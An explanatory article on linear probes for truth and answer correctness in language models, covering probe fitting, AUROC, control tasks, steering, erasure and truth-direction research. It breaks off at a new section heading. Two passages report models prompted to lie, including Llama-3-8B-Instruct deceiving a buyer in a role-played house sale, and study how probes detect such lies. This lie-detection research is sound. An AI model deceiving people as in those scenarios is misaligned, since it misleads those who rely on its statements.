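# Linear probes for truth and factual recall in language models, and whether they show self-knowledge

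## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe can accurately identify past-tense sentences from those numbers, then the numbers contain information about tense in a form that is easy to extract.

In the past few years, researchers have trained probes on large language models to separate true statements from false ones. They have also trained probes to predict, before a model begins its answer to a question, whether the answer will be correct. Both kinds often work well. How far this supports the conclusion that language models know what is true, or that they know what they know, depends on what a probe measures.

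### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download and inspect, has about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

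Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately and does much of the retrieval of stored facts. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

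This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, adopts this description. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer, and most probes use activations from the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace its contents, something that layer 5 wrote can still be there at layer 20, whether or not any later component uses it.

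### Making a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts, each labeled yes or no, runs them through the frozen model, and saves the activation at a chosen token and layer. A few thousand texts give a few thousand points in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions. The researcher then looks for a direction in that space that separates the points labeled yes from those labeled no.

A probe usually reads the activations at the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use it because attention only carries information forwards, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose a position by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict. Then they swapped in activations from the same prompt with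 Toronto in Chicago's place, one position and one layer at a time. If a swap pushed the verdict towards "TRUE", that activation mattered to the outcome. The activations that mattered were over the city's name, around the full stop at the end of the statement, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark built their probes on the activations at the end of the statement. The word just before the full stop was a worse place to probe because activations there sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or not.

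Researchers mostly find the best layer to probe by trial and error. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested every second layer in models below 10 billion parameters and every fourth in larger ones. The best layer was typically between the middle and the end of the model. They chose it using 10,000 questions reserved for that purpose, which was sensible because the best of many layers will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

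There are two common ways to fit the direction. Write h for an activation, w for the direction, and μ for the average activation in the training set. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the centred coordinates into a probability:

p(label = 1) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w until the labels of the training examples come out as probable as possible. (Many versions also fit a constant term; Poulis and colleagues leave it out.) Difference of means needs no such search. Average the activations with label 1 to get m₁, average those with label 0 to get m₀, and subtract:

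w = m₁ − m₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, makes the score a distance along the direction.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two true statements have activations (4, 3) and (2, 3), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (0, −3). The averages are (3, 3) and (0, −1), so w is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint μ is (1.5, 1). A new statement with activation (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 0) after centring, and its score is (0.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.3. The score is slightly above zero, so the probe places the statement just on the true side.

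Logistic regression picks a different direction for the same four points. Because a line through μ can separate them perfectly, training drives w towards the direction that leaves the widest gap on either side of the line. Here that direction is (2, 1), about 27 degrees from (3, 4), and only the two points nearest the line determine it. Marks and Tegmark regard this as a weakness. If the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated property to keep the classes cleanly apart. The result is a good classifier but a poor estimate of the truth direction. Difference of means does not tilt, but the tilt helps when the aim is only to classify more data of the same kind, so Marks and Tegmark put it back for that purpose with a correction for how the coordinates vary together.

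### Scoring a probe by counting pairs

The usual metric for a probe is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the probe gives the positive example the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1.0, and a perfectly backwards one gives 0.

Say the statement at (2, 1) turns out to be true, and three more statements arrive that played no part in the fitting.

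| Activation | Label | Score along (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | true | 2.3 |
| (2, 1) | true | 0.3 |
| (3, 1) | false | 0.9 |
| (1, −1) | false | −1.9 |

Pairing each true statement with each false one gives four pairs. The true statement with a score of 2.3 scores higher than both false ones. The true statement with a score of 0.3 scores higher than the false one at −1.9 but lower than the one at 0.9. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

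The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If 10 were added to every score, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a rule that calls every positive score "true" would then get half the statements wrong. This makes the AUROC convenient for testing a probe on a new dataset where all the scores have shifted, but it also means that a high AUROC does not provide a working cut-off. The logistic-regression direction (2, 1) puts these four statements in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.75. Because two probes can have the same AUROC and point in noticeably different directions, a high AUROC does not identify *the* direction along which the model represents a property.

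### Truth of a statement, correctness of an answer

The probing method does not depend on what the labels mean. Work on truth and knowledge uses two kinds of label, which Poulis and colleagues call input-truth and output-truth, though the literature often merges them.

With input-truth, the text is a complete statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the label records whether it is true. The label depends only on the facts, so it is the same for every model. A direction that separates true statements from false ones is called a truth direction.

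In the version of output-truth most relevant to self-knowledge, the text is a question, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The researcher saves the activation at the question's last token, lets the model answer, and grades the answer. The label is 1 if *this* model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, so the same question may be labeled 1 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0 for one with 8 billion. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built labels like this for six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, and turned off random sampling so that the labels wouldn't depend partly on chance. A correctness direction is a direction that separates the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong.

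Truth directions and correctness directions are easy to confuse because both get described with the word "truth". But a correctness probe is applied before the model has answered, so whatever it detects must concern the question or the state the question has put the model in. A model's activations could perfectly separate true from false statements about capital cities without indicating in advance which capitals the model will fail to recall, and the reverse is also possible. Evidence for one direction is therefore not evidence for the other, and only the correctness label is about the model.

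### Why decodable does not mean used

Linear probes on the layers of deep networks go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, and made sure that the measurements did not influence the network. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the image than that layer does. Yet in the image classifier ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block they measured. They attributed this to the network rearranging the information into a more convenient form. Similarly, the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain the same information as the displayed photograph, but a person can recognize the lion much more easily in the photograph.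 A linear probe detects information that is in the convenient form.

When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). A successful probe, in turn, does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in a review of the method titled *Probing Classifiers*, questioned whether the model uses this information, which early work had mostly taken for granted. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its score does not measure what the model does with the information.

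Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features aligned with a truth probe also drive the model's answers, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct prompted to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The top hundred features on the two lists had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The contrast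 was weaker, 12 percent against 8.5, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Alignment with a probe is therefore only a weak guide to what drives the output.

The size of the gap also seems to vary by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes for relations between a category and its members. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe directions predicted the relation and had a fair amount of control over the model's next word. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the relation reasonably well but had little control over the next word.

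### The standard checks

A high score can have several causes besides the interesting one, and researchers have a check for most of them.

The most basic check is to test the probe on held-out examples from the same dataset. This catches memorising but misses any shortcut that works across the whole dataset. A more serious test is transfer, which means training the probe on one dataset and testing it on another with different topics or sentence forms. The two tests can give very different results. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind but ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards.

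The probe may also have learned something visible in the text itself, such as that questions about obscure villages are harder than questions about Paris. Researchers can test for this with an input-only baseline, a classifier that gets the text but none of the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on question embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) from a separate OpenAI system. If such a baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no reason to think the model has any special signal.

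A probe may also be accurate because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this using ELMo, an early language model, and probes for parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word a random tag, fixed across all its occurrences, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the difference between real and control accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. This is a major reason researchers prefer linear probes.

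Belinkov notes that random tags for words do not transfer easily to whole sentences, and later work has had to adapt the idea. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperform the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

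All of these checks concern whether the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation while the model runs:

new h = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. If pushing along a truth direction makes the model call false statements true, then something downstream responds to that direction. It does not follow that the direction means what its label suggests. Barez and colleagues warn that one push can disturb several features at once, or get its effect by a route the model does not normally take.

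Erasure goes the other way and removes the component along the direction:

new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If erasing a probe's direction lowers a model's performance, the usual inference is that the model needed the information, and if performance doesn't change, that it did not. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither inference is safe. After erasing the probe's direction in small models that track things like bracket depth, Jiang trained a fresh probe on what remained, and it was as accurate as the original in every case. Suppose an activation holds the label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Erasure leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still find y in the second copy. If the model relied on the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information survived. If it relied on the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it depends on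 y completely. Jiang therefore proposes erasing and refitting until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from erasing the same number of random directions. This procedure lowered the relative accuracy of two small pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Information in a non-linear form can still survive the procedure.

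### Four things "the model knows whether it knows" may mean

Suppose a correctness probe passes every check that its builders apply. Someone who then announces that the model knows whether it knows the answer could be making any of four claims:

1. The information is present: the model's activations allow a probe to predict whether its answer will be right.
2. The information is the model's own, and an outsider who saw the same question would not have it.
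3. The model acts on the information, for instance by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong.
4. The model represents the information as a fact about itself, and not only as a fact about the question.

Held-out data and control labels help show whether information is present in a model's states, and steering and erasure help show whether it affects what the model does. Judging whether the information is the model's own requires a further idea, which philosophers of mind call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without consulting any evidence, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. Similarly, a language model has privileged access if its states carry information about itself that an outside observer of the same input lacks.

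In practice the outside observer is another model. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to a model's reports about its own settings. With probes, the comparison is between a self-probe, which predicts a model's correctness from that model's own activations, and a peer probe, which uses another model's activations on the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides an activation into a public part, which any model that processes the question could have, and a private part specific to the one model, such as whether its memory retrieval succeeded. If the self-probe outperforms the peer probe, that is evidence of a private part that predicts correctness.

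When a self-probe outperforms the observer, the researcher has accessed the information, but this is not yet evidence that the model can. Aoki and colleagues' stricter definition requires both that the observer cannot recover the information from the input and output texts and that the model can access it.

The later claims also don't all depend on the earlier ones. A model might decline questions about obscure villages just because their names are rare. Any observer could see that, so the model would be acting on information that is not its own in any interesting sense. Alternatively, its activations might hold a private trace of a failed retrieval that no later layer uses. That information would be the model's own but would have no effect on its behavior.

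## The view that models represent truth along a common direction

Some researchers think that capable language models compute whether a statement is true and represent the result along one direction in activation space, which is the same for statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Their main argument is that if a probe trained on statements about cities also separates true translations from false ones, nothing peculiar to cities can explain its success on translations, and truth is the obvious thing that the two datasets share. In steering experiments, pushing activations along the direction can also change which statements the model labels true.

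### Two early methods

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without giving the probe any truth labels. They relied on a fact of logic: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, starts from pairs of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, of which exactly one is true. These might be a statement and its negation, or a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". CCS centres the activations of the two groups separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p, and training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

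loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The second term penalizes this lack of confidence and is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. A pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, and a pair scored 1 and 0 has no loss.

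A perfect solution stays perfect if every probability p is replaced with 1 − p, so CCS finds a direction but not which end of it is "true". The loss also isn't specific to truth, since any property that exactly one text in each pair has would satisfy it equally well.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected statements on several topics, labelled true or false, ran them through a model one at a time, and trained a small non-linear network on the activations to predict the labels. The network classified statements accurately, but all its training statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that it failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

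### Simple statements on unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark tested the common-direction view on cleaner data. Earlier datasets contained confusing, elaborate or deliberately misleading statements, so a probe might have failed because the model did not understand the statement. They therefore wrote short, uncontroversial statements. One dataset is about which countries cities are in, another is about what Spanish words mean, and two more compare numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets contain negated versions of the city and Spanish statements, or pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They chose the wrong countries for the false city statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

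A direction that separates these statements might represent how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. Language models predict text, and "The city of Paris is in Italy" is both false and improbable. Negated statements help to distinguish truth from probability. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability the model assigned to the text was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. For the Spanish statements, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

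Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of 10,000 passages that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the affirmative Spanish statements, as the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability would predict. They did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Truth probes that succeed on both kinds of data must therefore use something besides probability.

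The transfer results are the best evidence for the common direction. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were more than 95 percent accurate on Spanish translations, whether Marks and Tegmark fitted them by logistic regression, difference of means or CCS. True number comparisons and true translations have no obvious superficial feature in common. Probes trained on "larger than" statements alone transferred less well on average, probably because a feature can correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other, and a probe trained on only one of them can rely on that feature.

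The common direction also seems to depend on model size. Marks and Tegmark plotted the number comparisons along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. This step uses no labels. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" did so in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction. Across the layers of the 13B model, affirmative and negated city statements separated in opposite directions at first, then at right angles, and later in roughly the same direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that models build more abstract features with scale and depth.

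### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark also steered with their probes' directions, to test whether the model uses them. One of these was the difference-of-means direction w, which they call the mass-mean direction. As a classifier it comes in two versions, without and with the correction for how the coordinates vary together. With h for a centred activation:

p(true) = σ(w · h), for new kinds of data

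p(true) = σ(w · Σ⁻¹h), for more data of the training kind

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around the average of their own class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. In the four-point example of the previous section, w was (3, 4). Around the class averages, the first coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and the second a variance of 2, and the two don't vary together. Dividing 3 by 0.5 and 4 by 2 gives (6, 2), a direction that relies mostly on the steadier first coordinate. If both classes are bell-shaped with the same spread, logistic regression finds this corrected direction with unlimited data. Marks and Tegmark used the uncorrected w for steering.

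The test prompt contained two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE and then a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement when it was false, and subtracted it when it was true. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Then they compared P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before and after:

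effect = (difference after the push − difference before) / (usual difference for the opposite class − difference before)

Suppose the difference is normally −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If the push raises the difference for false statements to +0.42, an increase of 1.02, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the push makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

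| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
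| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can reverse whether a model labels statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. In the 13B model, difference-of-means directions did this far better than logistic regression directions, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

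The last row complicates the common-direction view because the direction for *likely* text also had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark don't know why, but their best guess is that truth and probability are almost the same thing in the affirmative Spanish statements, the only ones they used for this test. The intervention therefore does less than the transfer experiments to rule out probability as the explanation. Another surprise was that, in the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the number probes' training data made them more accurate on Spanish but cut the effect of their difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones.

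### Two directions instead of one

Even in these experiments, a probe trained only on affirmative statements did poorly on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argue that such a probe mixes two directions, and that only one of them is a general truth direction. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used affirmative and negated statements on six topics. They approximate the activation of a statement as

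h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for that dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

If μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), then a difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements in this table has the direction (1, 2).

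| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. In the affirmative statements, the two coordinates always rise and fall together, so training on those statements alone can't determine which coordinate represents truth. When the training data also includes the negated statements, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). The second coordinate is zero in both averages, so the probe's direction is t_G alone.

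The second coordinate is +2 when the sentence pairs Paris with France and −2 when it pairs Paris with Italy, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So t_P tracks whether the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suspected such a feature, which they called "close association".

The equation also predicts when an affirmative-only probe will work. Its direction is t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. Multiplying the two gives

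(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks negated statements backwards, as Poulis and colleagues saw at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance, and if t_G is longer, it transfers to negated statements. So a probe can fail on negated statements even when the same activations contain a good general truth direction.

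Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-13B-chat and the base version of Llama-3-8B. To check the number of dimensions, they removed the differences between datasets in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computed the principal components of what remained. The first two accounted for over 60 percent of the truth-related variance and lay close to t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a significant third component. However, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements after they had removed both directions, which they attribute to features that correlate with truth within a single topic.

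The TTPD classifier combines the score along t_G with a correction for polarity. It was 93.9 percent accurate on topics held out of training, against 94.5 percent for ordinary logistic regression and 82.3 percent for CCS. All three were trained on both affirmative and negated statements, which seems to matter more for new topics than the choice between TTPD and logistic regression. TTPD did better than logistic regression on less familiar material, scoring 75.1 percent against 70.2 percent on statements with "and" or "or".

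The gap between TTPD and logistic regression was larger on text the model had written. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played roles in 52 scenarios, half of which gave it a reason to lie. In one, it played an estate agent who had to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. TTPD distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful replies with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. In a later presentation, Bürger and colleagues reported 93.8 percent accuracy for a linear classifier on these scenarios. A direction learned from textbook facts also worked on invented conversations, though 104 replies from one model are a small sample.

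### Which models have a consistent direction

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think the consistency of the truth direction depends on how capable the model is. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, topic by topic, in eight Llama models.

| Models | Topics on which the probes transferred, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
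| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues found that the choice among four probe types made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. They conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes.

The trend fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the LLaMA-2 family, but the criterion for transfer was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The conclusion about weaker models is also too strong if the equation of Bürger and colleagues is right. When a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails, the general direction may be absent, or it may be shorter than the polarity-sensitive one. Distinguishing these cases requires a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements.

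Two of their other experiments support a common direction more directly. In the first, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure came from training the model, not from training the probes. In the second, they trained probes on plain statements and applied them to questions paired with answers. Llama-3.1-8B had answered 55 percent of the trivia questions correctly. Among the answers the probe classified as true, 64 percent were correct. The improvement is modest, since the probe classified four in five answers as true, but the probe had to transfer from plain statements to trivia answers, which look quite different. This experiment tests truth directions rather than correctness directions, because they applied the probe to each answer after the model had produced it.

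Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for truth directions in 14 models, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The method does not train a probe. It uses minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which have the same subject and wording except for one content word:

1. Run both sentences through the model and save the activations at the final full stop. That token is the same in both, so the difference between "star" and "planet" can only show up there if earlier layers have carried it there.
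2. Subtract one activation from the other. This cancels most of what the two sentences share, including their topic.
3. Stack the differences from all the pairs into a matrix D, and use a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which they are largest overall.

Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair changes the sign of one row of D. The directions depend only on DᵀD, which stays the same because each row d contributes d dᵀ, and (−d)(−d)ᵀ = d dᵀ. The method therefore needs no labels for which sentence in a pair is true, except for a single choice of sign at the end. Someone must still write pairs that differ in truth, so the method is not unsupervised in the usual sense.

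In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this axis had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, close to a full linear probe's 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of often obscure facts, the axis scored 0.792 and the probe 0.854. Across the 14 models, the axis's AUROC ranged from 0.616 in OLMo-2-1B to 0.876 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Vicidomini suggests that one direction is enough when a model has learned the facts, and that the signal is otherwise weaker and more spread out.

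The results on negation show why testing a probe only on affirmative statements can mislead. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which is the average of the affirmative and negated truth directions, scored 0.954 on the same negated statements, so the model has a usable general direction. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, and the equation predicts a reversal.

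When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the largest direction of difference between true and false sentences in this model was close to the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P (cosine 0.959). Its cosine with the general truth direction, t_G, was only 0.157.

The common direction also works less well when the facts are more varied. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the Qwen axis fell to 0.638 while the full probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini also fitted a separate axis for each of 33 relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. The pattern of angles between these axes was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.798 after correcting for measurement noise. This is evidence of shared structure, but a single direction captures only part of it because the relations have related directions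 that are only partly the same.

### Why a truth direction would arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how a language model could learn to represent whether statements are true from next-token prediction alone. The explanation starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

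They offer some evidence about real text from a corpus of news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

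The core of the paper is a model small enough to analyse completely. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random. The first pair is therefore a clue to the second. Suppose ρ is 0.5. A model that ignores the clue can give "Tokyo" a probability of only about 0.5. A model that uses it can give "Tokyo" nearly 1 after "France, Paris" and spread its bets after "France, London". With many possible answers, the reduction in average loss on the last token approaches

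H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, so tracking truth helps only slightly when falsehoods are rare.

A transformer with one attention layer can do it as follows:

1. The layer learns which answer goes with which subject. On reading "France", it writes "Paris" into the residual stream and subtracts "France".
2. It also learns the reverse. On reading "Paris", it writes "France" and subtracts "Paris".
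3. Attention adds the contributions of the first two tokens. For "France, Paris" they cancel. For "France, London" they do not, because "London" writes "United Kingdom" and subtracts "London", and four unrelated terms are left over.
4. The activation is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one. The model next applies layer normalisation, which divides each activation by its length. After a true pair it divides by a small number, so the remembered answer for Japan stands out and the prediction is confident. After a false pair the same answer is diluted.

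Normalisation also makes truth linearly readable. In a simple example, each leftover term has length 1, so the four together have length 2, and every activation also contains a fixed component of length 1. After a true pair, the activation contains only the fixed component, so normalisation leaves it at 1. After a false pair, the total length is √(1² + 2²), about 2.24, so normalisation shrinks the fixed component to 0.45. A probe can separate the two cases by reading this component with a cut-off of 0.7. Before normalisation, the component was 1 in both cases and the leftover terms pointed in a different direction for each false pair, so no weighted sum could separate true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their model has a linear separator with normalisation but none without it.

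The mechanism also explains why the model memorises facts before truth becomes linearly readable. The contributions can cancel only once the layer has learned which answers go with which subjects. With ρ at 0.99, and with attention and embeddings also learned, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, and quite suddenly. At about the same time, the model stopped confidently predicting the correct answer after a false pair. Memorisation also came first when Ravfogel and colleagues trained ordinary small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, paired so that both were true or both were false.

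In Llama-3-8B, Ravfogel and colleagues could test only the consequences of the hypothesis. The correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that Llama computes truth in the same way as the small model, and Ravfogel and colleagues expect that it doesn't.

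The small model also leaves a gap in the case for a general direction, because it contains no negation. In this model, a "true" answer is just the one that usually follows its subject in the training data. The model therefore detects whether a subject and an answer belong together, which corresponds to what Bürger and colleagues call the polarity-sensitive direction. To represent truth in general, a model would have to combine that match with the presence or absence of "not". Co-occurrence would favor learning this combination, since true negated statements presumably appear alongside true affirmative ones, but the one-layer model does not show how a network learns it.

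## The view that truth probes read several task-bound signals

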